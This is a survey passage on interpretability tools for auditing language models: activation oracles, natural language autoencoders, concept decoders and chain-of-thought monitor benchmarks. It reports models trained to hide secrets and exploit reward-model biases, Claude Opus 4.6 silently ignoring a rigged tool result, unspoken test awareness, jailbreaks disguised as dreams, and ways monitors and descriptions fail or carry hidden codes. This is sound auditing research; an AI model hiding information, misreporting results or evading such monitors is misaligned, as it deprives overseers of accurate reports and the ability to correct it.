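Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that training an oracle on the model under suspicion can make the oracle worse at revealing the one thing the auditor wants to know, even though this training uses the kind of activations it has to read.

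They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3 8B to hide one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. They then trained oracles with the usual questions and answers, changing only the model that supplied the activations. The clearest results came from models that gave helpful hints about their word and had trained on nothing but this game:

| The oracle's training activations came from | Named the exact word | Named the word or something close |
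|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The 94% is far above the scores in earlier secret-word tests, probably partly because these models had no ordinary chat in their fine-tuning data. Other models had learned to refuse any request for the word. These models were harder for all the oracles to read, and the differences between oracles were smaller.

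An oracle's blind spot depended on which word the model it was trained on had hidden. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one. An oracle trained on a "moon" model did the reverse.

The failing oracles retained the information. Linear probes on an oracle's own activations, near the end of its computation, identified the hidden word far more often than chance. These probes may partly have detected which fine-tuned model the activations came from, a limitation that Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge for their probes on the original activations. Their intervention gives better evidence: when they removed the effects of the oracle's training from layers 18 to 23, the probability of the hidden word rose again, but doing the same in the early layers did not help.

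Nobody has established exactly how the blind spot arises. A trace of the secret word may have been present in every training activation, whatever the question, without ever helping the oracle answer, in which case training would have taught the oracle to ignore it. Training the oracle on a more varied set of models might prevent this, but Bersia and Gaintseva have not tested it, and their results cover only one base model.

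An auditor could not have relied on low confidence to detect these failures either, because the failing oracles were often confident in a wrong word. A better safeguard is to train the oracle on the model as it was before the suspicious fine-tuning, as Karvonen and colleagues did. This works when the auditor has an earlier version and knows which stage of training to suspect. If the model acquired a hidden trait during its main training, there may be no clean version similar enough to use.

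## Natural language autoencoders and predictive concept decoders

Researchers can train an activation oracle only on questions whose answers they already know, which usually means questions about the text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't require known answers, because its training target is the activation. One language model describes the activation in words, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from those words alone. Training rewards descriptions from which the second model can rebuild the activation closely.

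Two groups developed the idea independently. In March, *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* (Chalnev, 2026) described a small version. In May, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presented NLAs for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

### From activation to text and back

Both halves of an NLA start as copies of the model under study. The first half, the verbalizer, gets a fixed prompt with a placeholder token. The researchers put the activation h in the placeholder's position, and the verbalizer writes a description z of four or five short passages. The second half, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It processes z, and a learned linear map plus a constant turns its activation for the last token into an estimate of h, written AR(z). Training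 tries to reduce

loss = average of |h − AR(z)|²

The researchers first scale every h to length 1, so an NLA ignores the activation's original length, as an activation oracle does. They report the quality of the reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of |h − m|²)

Here m is the average activation. An FVE of 1 means the reconstruction is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than guessing m every time. If guessing m gives an average squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

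Plain copies of the model make a poor starting point because the verbalizer, which has never received a later layer's activation as input, writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first cut passages off at a random token and had Claude Opus 4.5 list what a language model would probably be tracking there. They trained the verbalizer to write this list from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the list. This stage brought the FVE to about 0.3–0.4.

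The two halves then train together. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the verbalizer's descriptions as input and the true activations as targets. The verbalizer affects the loss only through the words it samples, so it learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller reconstruction error. In the version for open models, it samples several descriptions of the same activation. If four descriptions lead to errors of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45, the average is 0.30, so training makes the first two more likely and the last one less likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the style of the summaries helps keep the text readable. By the end of training, the FVE reaches 0.6–0.8.

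The descriptions also became more informative during training. All three NLAs improved on five tests in which the researchers knew something that the activation should encode, though some gains were small. On classification questions, the Opus 4.6 NLA rose from 83% to 86%. A language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the tests are better for comparing NLAs than for showing that an NLA provides information beyond the text.

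### Why a good reconstruction can come from a bad description

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that an NLA's text can identify an activation while describing it wrongly. A successful reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves a similar point. Suppose the verbalizer swaps the words "honest" and "deceptive" in every description, and the reconstructor swaps them back before it rebuilds the activation. The reconstructions are as good as before, but a person who reads the descriptions would believe the opposite of the truth. So even a perfect reconstruction score can't guarantee what a person will learn from the text.

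In *How robust are natural language autoencoders?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) tried to produce a misleading NLA. They trained one NLA for Qwen2.5 7B from normal summaries and another from summaries that Claude had written to be false. The first reached an FVE of 0.70 and the second 0.68. When Claude Opus 4.8 compared the descriptions with the source text, it rated 7.6% of the first NLA's claims as plausible and only 0.7% of the second's. The first NLA's figure had fallen from 21% during reinforcement learning.

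One likely reason is that the last passage of a description, which covers the final token, does most of the work. Claude usually quoted that token correctly even when told to make everything up. An NLA trained on the last passage alone reached an FVE of 0.67. (The experiments used one small model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's recipe, so a larger NLA may depend less on its starting summaries.)

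Training removes text that is useless for reconstruction. When Zhang and Turner ended every summary with a call for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps. A false claim about the right topic is harder to remove because it can still help the reconstructor.

The loss can also fail to reward a description that is true. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, show that the smallest possible average error for a given description is

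2 − 2|μ|

where μ is the average of all the activations that would lead to that description. Suppose h is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The description "horizontal" correctly rules out two of the four, but the other two still average to zero. The best possible error stays at 2, as it would be with no description at all.

The two halves could also develop a hidden code, in which the wording carries information that a person can't see. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. The FVE fell much further when they removed contradictions or cut a description to two or three sentences, but those edits also remove information. In some early runs without the starting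 summaries, the descriptions did degenerate into garbled text while the FVE rose.

Denamganaï ran a different check, using a reconstructor that had never trained with the verbalizer. For Qwen2.5 7B, it was no worse than the original reconstructor at using the descriptions to recognise true accounts of a conversation. For Gemma 3 12B, the original reconstructor did better on some tests, so it and the verbalizer may have developed private conventions. Such conventions were not the main reason the descriptions were misleading, since both NLAs were poor at separating true accounts from false ones.

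### The tool that returned 492

Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, auditors at Anthropic noticed that it sometimes ignored a tool's output when the result was surprising. In one test, a user gave it an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to run code. The testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately.

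Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the NLA to successive tokens of the transcript. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then returned to this stored answer. References to deception and an incorrect result appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy as it answered and had not planned to deceive.

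They checked this account with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model was still processing the problem. The final answer drew on both the stored result and the tool's result, but more heavily on the stored one. The graph supports the claim about where 491 came from but doesn't test the claim about intent, which depends on certain words being absent from the earlier descriptions.

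A second case from the audit provided a better test of the NLA, because its descriptions pointed to something nobody had yet found. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the reply. In one transcript, they did so before the word "vodka", the first plausible clue in the prompt. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply, and later found such examples in the data.

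An NLA can also be used to intervene on the model. Researchers edit a description, rebuild both versions and add the difference to the model's activation:

change = AR(edited description) − AR(original description)

Opus 4.6 normally completes a couplet about someone grabbing a carrot with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description of the model's internal state at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced the rabbit words in that description with mouse words and applied the change to the model. About half the time, it then ended the second line with "mouse" or "house".

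In another test, the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model much more likely to give an odd number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description had captured what the model believed about its reward. Šekrst and Geld propose a weaker reading, in which the change acts like a new instruction that even numbers lose points. The experiment shows that the state affects the model's choice, but a belief, a stored instruction or a leaning towards even numbers might all respond to the change in the same way.

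### Signs that a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the NLA to look for this recognition in Opus 4.6 when the model's own text gave no sign of it. They took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, and a language model graded the NLA's description of each one. They counted the transcript as aware if at least one description referred to a test.

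Like maximum pooling, this rule can turn rare errors on individual descriptions into a noticeable rate of false alarms on transcripts. If one description in 1,000 triggered a false alarm and the errors were independent, the rule would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts.

As a control, the researchers graded 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work. The rule flagged two (4%), both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, compared with less than 1% for real conversations on Claude.ai. The 4% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 50 transcripts, so chance could easily explain a rate just above 5%, but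 it is unlikely to explain 26%.

On the blackmail test, the NLA's rate was too low, since it was below the share of transcripts in which the model openly wrote that it suspected a test. Part of the reason is that 50 tokens are a small sample of a reply several thousand tokens long, and the model may state its suspicion in a single sentence. But the descriptions gave no sign of awareness even at tokens right next to that sentence. A transcript with no flagged descriptions is therefore poor evidence that the model believed the situation was real.

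In one further experiment, adding a direction associated with being tested to the model's activations raised the NLA's measure on all six evaluations, and subtracting it lowered the measure. In another, rewriting prompts to look more realistic did not raise the measure on any of 11 evaluations, though several of the differences were within noise.

These results show that the measure tracks some difference between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld point out that this could be a prompt's artificial style or a benchmark's format rather than a belief about being tested. The distinction matters most for SWE-bench, where some descriptions named the benchmark, because a model can recognise a familiar format without treating the task as unreal. The percentages also don't measure the model's confidence, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using them only for comparisons.

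### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

In the most demanding test, an automated auditor with access to an NLA investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers had trained this model on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of the reward models used in training. The model had then learned to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. To succeed, the auditor had to discover that the model had learned that these quirks exploited known flaws in reward models.

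With the NLA but no access to the training data, the auditor won 12–15% of the time. Without the NLA, it won less than 3% of the time, even with other tools such as an SAE. The researchers trained both the NLA and the SAE on general text that did not include the documents about the study. The SAE revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the idea of reward-model bias that connected them.

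When the auditor could search all of the training data, the NLA still raised the win rate and the SAE still did not. When it could search only the early training data, which contained the invented study, searching worked well by itself and the NLA added nothing. The auditor with only the early data also did better than the one with all the data, which tended to look for the cause in the later stages of training and so missed the documents containing the study.

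The researchers extended an earlier study's grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internal states. This seems fair, since the old rules undervalued such evidence, but it means the win rates depend partly on what counts as finding the cause. The NLA also did little to help the auditor find more of the individual quirks.

The NLA's verbalizer started as a copy of the target, so it had also learned about the Oxford study and might have written about it from memory rather than from the activations. But memory alone wouldn't easily explain why the layer mattered so much. NLAs trained on activations from just before the middle of the model produced terms related to reward models, while those trained on activations from two thirds of the way through mentioned specific biases but not the general idea. Previous work had found the relevant features at the earlier of these two layers.

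### Themes, details and invented quotations

NLAs confabulate a great deal. For a passage about Korean historical records, the Opus 4.6 NLA produced an explanation that wrongly described the text as mentioning a particular chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. The false details usually fit the subject, as this one does. Zhang and Turner cite Anthropic's finding that 64% of this NLA's claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about other details.

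To find out which claims to trust, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the claims at a text's final token with the descriptions at the tokens just before it. They found that claims that recurred were more likely to be true. An investigator can apply this check to any transcript, but it requires running the NLA several times.

The reconstructor is a weaker check. If a claim reflects something in the activation, deleting it from the description should make the reconstruction worse. On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim on the right topic also worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one, and the results for individual passages were too noisy to show whether a given claim was true.

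Dingeto (2026) found in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* that a probe was a more useful check, since it ranked a verbalizer's true claims above its false ones. This check only helps with content that someone has already trained a probe to detect.

Lek and colleagues examined the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A language model given only the descriptions answered 79–86% of questions about the source text correctly and picked the true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. But another judge compared the descriptions with the text and found 76–93% of their claims unsupported or contradicted. These figures may overstate the error rate, because a correct claim about the model's internal processing could count as unsupported, but the contradicted claims are wrong.

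It is unclear whether training makes this worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning, but when Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models with the same recipe, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as the FVE rose. Lek and colleagues then tried a different reward in a method called Flow-NLA. Its reconstructor gets the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and has to remove the noise. In the example with four directions, noise might make (1, 0) hard to tell from (0, 1). The word "horizontal" distinguishes them, so including it now increases the reward. The table gives the share of claims that the judge found unsupported or contradicted.

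| Model | Anthropic's released NLA | New NLA, same recipe | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | None released | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as useful for answering questions, but most of their claims still lacked support in the text.

A more direct remedy is to reward true claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added 50 training steps in which a language model judge rewarded claims it could verify in the text and penalised false ones. Accuracy improved substantially, with little harm to other abilities except detecting concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. The reward also covers only claims that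 a judge can check against the text, while investigators usually want an NLA for claims that can't be checked this way.

### Information that does not reach the text

An NLA can miss something that a linear probe reads easily. Chalnev compared the two on activations from the middle layer of Qwen3 8B, using a separate language model to answer each question from the written description:

| Property | Linear probe | Description |
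|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Gender in a biography | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Sports news or other news | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Past tense or not | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Singular or plural | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Language of the text | 99.5% | 50.7% |

Unsurprisingly, the probes did better than the verbalizer, since only they had labelled examples of each property. The failure on languages came partly from training only on English text, and adding other languages raised the score to 78.5%. The contrast was clearer on arithmetic problems with two-digit answers, where the descriptions never contained the right answer but a linear probe on the same activations always identified its first digit.

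Yet Chalnev's descriptions identified activations well. When the second model rebuilt an activation from its description, the original was the nearest match among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. The descriptions often kept the structure of a scene but changed its contents. For example, Alice giving apples to Bob became Sarah giving away marbles.

Denamganaï measured this gap on Anthropic's released NLAs. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote a true account and several false ones that changed one or two claims. A second model had to pick the true account using only the NLA's description. Scores were scaled so that shuffled descriptions give 0% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. The second model scored 12% for Qwen2.5 7B and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B, compared with 92–100% when it had the transcript. Matching descriptions to their conversations was much easier, with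 scores of 58–74% for Qwen.

A transcript is naturally a better source than an NLA for facts about the transcript itself. The more important test was whether an NLA could reveal that a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. Denamganaï determined whether it had by running the model again without the hint. A linear probe could detect the hint's effect from the activations of both models, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and language models that read them recovered little of the information. So when an NLA doesn't mention an influence on the model's answer, the activation may still contain a trace of it.

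NLAs also seldom connect a cause with its effect. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked automated predictors whether a change to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 replies when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". Predictors with access to an NLA did no better than those that read only the transcript. The NLA's descriptions usually covered both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

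Bazzani and Mossing found a case where NLAs do help. They asked Qwen3 8B to infer a blogger's age group, the period of a book or a writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the request, Qwen was more accurate reading NLA descriptions of its own activations than reading the original text. The activations apparently contained cues that Qwen could not report when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so a stronger model might have made the same inferences without an NLA.

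More training does not always add more of this information to the text. Scores on all of Bazzani and Mossing's tests improved during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, the descriptions got worse at revealing a book's period and the method behind a mathematical answer, although reconstruction kept improving. A developer who chooses the version with the highest FVE may therefore pick one that is worse for auditing.

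### Layers, costs and cheaper oracles

Anthropic's NLAs each read one layer, so they can miss information at other layers. Bazzani and Mossing found that, for some models trained to keep a secret word, their standard NLA revealed the word more often when given activations from an earlier layer than the one it was trained on. They then built a version that takes activations from 28 layers at once. It was better at finding the secret words and did about as well or better on their other tests.

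Training an NLA takes a lot of compute because it involves two language models. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute, since it writes about 500 tokens for every activation. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take five million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to do this for much longer transcripts.

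Averaging activations over a window of tokens takes less compute but can dilute the signal, as it does for probes. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, wider windows made secret words harder to find, because the signal was concentrated at the start of the reply. When a model was inventing facts, wider windows helped until they extended beyond the invented passage.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether an NLA makes a good starting point for an activation oracle. They fine-tuned verbalizers from different stages of NLA training to answer questions. These oracles beat one that had received only the fine-tuning, but more NLA training beforehand did not reliably improve them. Oracles that had first learned to reproduce the preceding tokens were often about as good and took less compute to train. But on one test, some of those with the most training of this kind ignored the question and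 reproduced the preceding text. These results only modestly support Bauer and colleagues' hope that NLAs will lead to much better oracles.

### Predictive concept decoders

It is hard to tell which part of an activation led an NLA to make a particular claim. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, address this by passing only a short list of concepts from the activation to the model that answers questions. Their encoder works much like a TopK SAE and keeps 16 of 32,768 concepts for each token. The decoder is a language model that receives the resulting vectors and a question. The encoder never receives the question, so it can't tailor the list to the expected answer.

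Huang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce trained the two parts together on web text. Llama 3.1 8B processed 32 tokens of a passage, and the decoder learned to predict the next 16 tokens from the concepts active on the last 16 of the 32. The encoder therefore learns to keep information that helps predict the text that follows, whereas an SAE learns to reconstruct an activation. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama had assumed about a user, such as whether the person was married.

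*Predictive Concept Decoders* tested its system on gender and age, which were left out of the question-answering training. With enough training on web text, the system matched a LatentQA reader that had access to the full activations. A decoder that used a standard SAE's features instead did poorly, so training the encoder and decoder together was important.

The case studies had mixed results. In one, prompts tricked Llama into giving dangerous instructions, and the decoder had to report what Llama's internal states represented before it replied. When the request was disguised as a dream, the decoder recognised the harmful action 50% of the time, while LatentQA and direct questioning of Llama succeeded less than 30% of the time. On a more complicated trick, removing the limit on the number of concepts more than tripled the decoder's success rate, so the limit had been discarding information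 the decoder needed.

In another test, the prompt gave Llama a secret shortcut for answering a hard question about prime numbers. When asked how it got the answer, Llama usually made up a clever method. The decoder without the concept limit reported the shortcut most often, with LatentQA close behind. But both read activations from the prompt that contained the shortcut, so text inversion could explain their success. A third test, in which the researchers injected a concept that appeared nowhere in the text, rules this out. The decoder named the concept much more often than LatentQA or Llama itself. However, an SAE's list of active features contained more relevant entries than the encoder's, so the decoder's advantage came from its ability to use the list.

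The concepts can also help examine a surprising answer from the decoder. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually gave the user's safety as the reason, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. A concept related to legal matters was among the most active on 48 of 50 such requests. This is weaker support for the decoder's answer than it seems, because the concept's description also covers full stops and references to future events, and the decoder based its answers on the same list of active concepts.

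A better example is Llama's incorrect answer that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The decoder mentioned dates and times in about 30% of cases, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90%. Earlier research had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the error. That intervention is much stronger evidence that dates contribute to the error than the decoder's agreement with its own concepts.

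## Comparing readers on the same task and choosing one

Researchers usually test a new reader on their own models and tasks, so you can't rank readers by comparing scores from different papers. A fair ranking should test every reader on the same examples and include a monitor that reads only text, because that is the easiest alternative to build.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that text monitors may catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found, for example, that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. This makes it more urgent to find out which readers detect information that the text doesn't contain.

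### Nine tasks about written reasoning

In March 2026, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues released a testbed of nine tasks in *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails*, which describes a five-task version of the testbed, reports that language models already do very well on existing monitoring benchmarks. The team therefore looked for tasks on which reading the chain of thought is not enough.

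A single run of a model makes a poor label because the model samples its words at random. If a half-finished chain of thought leads to "yes" 60% of the time, one continuation doesn't reveal that rate. For most tasks, the researchers therefore ran the model many times on the same input and based the label on all the results, often discarding unclear cases.

The study compared linear, attention and SAE probes with a word-frequency classifier (TF-IDF), which scores a text by a weighted sum of how often it uses each word. It also prompted GPT-5.2 to read the reasoning and reply with a yes/no verdict or a score from 0 to 100. Some of these prompts included a few labelled examples.

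The main measure was

score = true positive rate × true negative rate

where the true negative rate is the share of negatives that the reader leaves unflagged. A reader that is right about 90% of each class scores 0.81, and one that flips a fair coin scores 0.25. A reader that always answers "yes" scores 0, because its true negative rate is 0. A score below 0.25 can therefore come from a badly placed threshold as well as from a failure to rank the examples.

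### Predicting when reasoning will stop

Qwen3-32B often keeps checking an answer long after finding it. In one example, it checked the same answer 13 times without changing it. The task is to read an unfinished chain of thought and predict whether the model is about to stop.

The researchers cut the reasoning just before a passage where the model stated an answer, so that even the negative examples looked close to finished. They sampled 50 continuations from each cut and labeled an example only if at least 45 of them agreed, positive if the reasoning ended between 20 and 60 tokens later and negative if it ran for more than 200 tokens.

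Longer chains of thought are more likely to be near their end, so a reader could have scored well by measuring length. To prevent this, the researchers balanced positives and negatives within each 500-token band of length. They did the same within each prompt, so that recognising the prompt would not help.

The final test used 58 unfinished solutions to mathematical puzzles. In the in-distribution condition, the training data also came from mathematical and logic puzzles. In the OOD condition, it came from chemistry, ethical dilemmas, reading comprehension and mixed reasoning problems. All three kinds of probe had an AUROC above 0.90 in the OOD condition. The SAE probe and the word-frequency classifier scored higher with the OOD training data than with puzzles, probably because the OOD data was more varied.

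The GPT-5.2 monitors did much worse, mainly because they nearly always predicted that the reasoning would stop. Half the examples were positive, but the monitors that gave scores flagged 93% of all examples in the OOD condition. A monitor that flagged 93% at random would score 0.93 × 0.07, or about 0.07. Their in-distribution AUROC was 0.60 to 0.62, so a better threshold would have helped only a little.

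Ivanova and colleagues take this as a sign that language-model monitors miss part of a model's reasoning. But the word-frequency classifier, which had no access to activations, also beat the monitors by a wide margin, so at least some of the signal was in the text and GPT-5.2 failed to use it. The probes also trained on about 46,000 examples, while the monitors received a handful at most.

### No reader won everywhere

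The other tasks gave quite different rankings:

| Task | Result on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|
| Will the reasoning stop soon? | Probes and word frequencies far ahead of GPT-5.2 |
| Will Gemma 3 27B, told repeatedly that it is wrong, use a command to delete itself? | Linear and SAE probes best |
| Will this reasoning raise or lower the confidence the model later reports? | All near chance |
| Did the user's opinion change the answer? | Word frequencies lost least; probes and monitors fell to about chance |
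| Did a professor's hint change the answer? | Attention probe best, at 0.67 |
| Is this an unusual answer for the model to give? | Most barely above chance |
| Is this reasoning unusually long or short for the prompt? | GPT-5.2 strong, with the attention probe about level |
| How undecided is the model at this point? | All worse than guessing the average |
| Which sentences should a shortened version keep? | No method good |

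On average across the seven yes/no tasks, every probe and the word-frequency classifier beat every GPT-5.2 monitor on unfamiliar data. But seven tasks is a small sample, and the training data gave the trained classifiers a large advantage. The word-frequency classifier and the attention probes had the best typical scores.

The hint task shows how much a ranking can change with the data. On familiar questions, GPT-5.2 scored 0.77, the linear probe 0.66 and word frequencies 0.65. On unfamiliar questions about everyday physical tasks, GPT-5.2 without examples fell to 0.46 and word frequencies to 0.40. The hint always pointed to the right answer. In an easier version where the hint could be wrong, monitors had reached an AUROC above 0.96, often just by checking whether the model's answer was correct.

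On the task about the user's opinion, a baseline that used only the model's uncertainty about its answer had an AUROC of 0.83, competitive with the best readers. A probe could therefore do well on this task by detecting uncertainty, without detecting sycophancy.

*When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, a later version of the testbed, adds human reviewers and a language-model agent equipped with interpretability tools. The reviewers often did no better than chance, and again no method was consistently best. A combination of methods, chosen on familiar data and scored on unfamiliar data, beat the human reviewers on six of seven tasks. The combination's score is a more realistic estimate of what an investigator could achieve than the best single score on each task, because an investigator doesn't know in advance which reader will do best.

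### Pando and the value of gradients

The testbed measures whether a reader can recognise a property of one text. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether internal access helps someone predict what a model will do next. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small model, to make yes/no decisions by hidden rules. In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy. It receives ten facts, such as the level of oversight and whether logging is on, and its rule depends on one to four of them.

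A third of the models also learned to explain their real rule, a third learned to explain a false rule based on other facts, and the rest learned only to answer. An internal method can add little when a model already explains itself honestly, and many earlier tests did not control for that.

Zhong and colleagues state the limit formally. Let I be the information, in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), that a tool's output gives about the model's next decision beyond the examples and the explanation. Then

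gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

If I is zero, no tool can help. If it is 0.005, the gain can be at most five percentage points.

In every test, GPT-5.1 received ten of the model's decisions, plus the output of one method on the same ten cases, and wrote a rule. GPT-4.1 then applied the rule to 90 new cases. The table gives the percentage of the model's decisions that GPT-4.1 predicted correctly.

| Added to the ten examples | No explanation trained | Honest explanation | False explanation |
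|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

The gradient method measures how much a small change to the tokens for each fact would change the model's preference for "yes" over "no". Relevance patching refines the same idea. These two were the only internal methods that clearly helped, and none of the others beat the ten examples alone by more than half a point. Asking the model to explain itself worked best when its explanations were honest and made results worse when they were not.

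Whether a fact belonged to the rule explained 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but only 2% of the variation in the logit lens's. The logit lens's scores depended mostly on which fact was being scored, regardless of what the model did with it. This suggests that the lens read information present in the activations, while the gradients measured what the model used.

The gradients' advantage is smaller than it looks. Zhong and colleagues also tried a simple program that takes a majority vote among decision trees consistent with the ten examples. Without access to the model's internals, it scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5, close to the gradient methods. The program was given the fact that the rule was a decision tree, which an auditor of a real model would not know. But its results show that GPT-5.1 had not used all the information in the examples, so the gradients may have helped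 partly by making up for that.

*Pando* did not test linear probes, oracles or natural language autoencoders. Its SAEs were trained on the original Gemma, so they may have lacked features for what fine-tuning added. The rules also concerned facts in separate, labelled parts of the input, which suits gradients. Gradients might help less when a decision depends on the tone of a whole conversation.

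### Probes, a lens and oracles on unspoken test awareness

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* compared three kinds of reader on one label. The researchers trained Qwen3.5 27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer when it recognised a test, and to stop mentioning tests in its reasoning. The readers, all built on the original model, had to predict the sign before it appeared. These are the median AUROCs over four datasets:

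| Reader | Versions tried | Median AUROC of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens | 22 | 0.717 |
| Linear probe | 10 | 0.661 |
| Activation oracle | 18 | 0.632 |

None of the three readers is good enough for a monitor, and on one dataset all three performed close to chance. Their ranking is also uncertain, because the researchers picked the best version of each after seeing the results, and they had the most versions of the lens to pick from.

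The label is also imperfect. The sign tended to appear on prompts where the original model's output noted that a question looked like a test item, but not on prompts where the output expressed suspicion about the motives behind a request. A reader that detected this suspicion would have lost points for it.

### Controls that a comparison needs

A text-only baseline should have the same text and, where possible, the same labelled examples as the reader. The testbed's word-frequency classifier is useful because it trains on exactly the same data as the probes. Prompting a language model instead tests whether an investigator with no training data needs activations at all, so it makes sense to report both baselines.

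A reader that is a language model should be run without activations as a control, as in the oracle test on censorship. Testing an untrained copy also helps. In the section-sign experiment, the oracle's best version had a median AUROC of 0.632, and the original model without the oracle's training had 0.362 on the same question. This gap overstates the gain from training, because the untrained model separated the prompts about as well in the opposite direction, and reversing its scores gives 0.638. When the researchers used the untrained model's own best version, it reached 0.580. If the best version is chosen for the reader, it should be chosen for the control in the same way.

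Testing readers on matched tokens from different contexts is the best guard against both text inversion and shortcuts in the prompt. This kind of test showed that the oracle relied on nearby words. The section-sign experiment gives an example of a prompt shortcut. In one of its datasets, prompts began with "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973.

An out-of-distribution test needs a check that the test data really differs from the training data. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) used a language model to search samples of its training data for the property that was supposed to be new in each test set. The model usually flagged less than 1% of conversations, mostly by mistake. The paper also confirmed that length and complexity did not distinguish the test sets from the training data.

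The out-of-distribution test should also include simple baselines. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studied probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. The probes did well on familiar data, but on unfamiliar data they almost never beat the probability the model had given its own answer, a baseline that needs no training.

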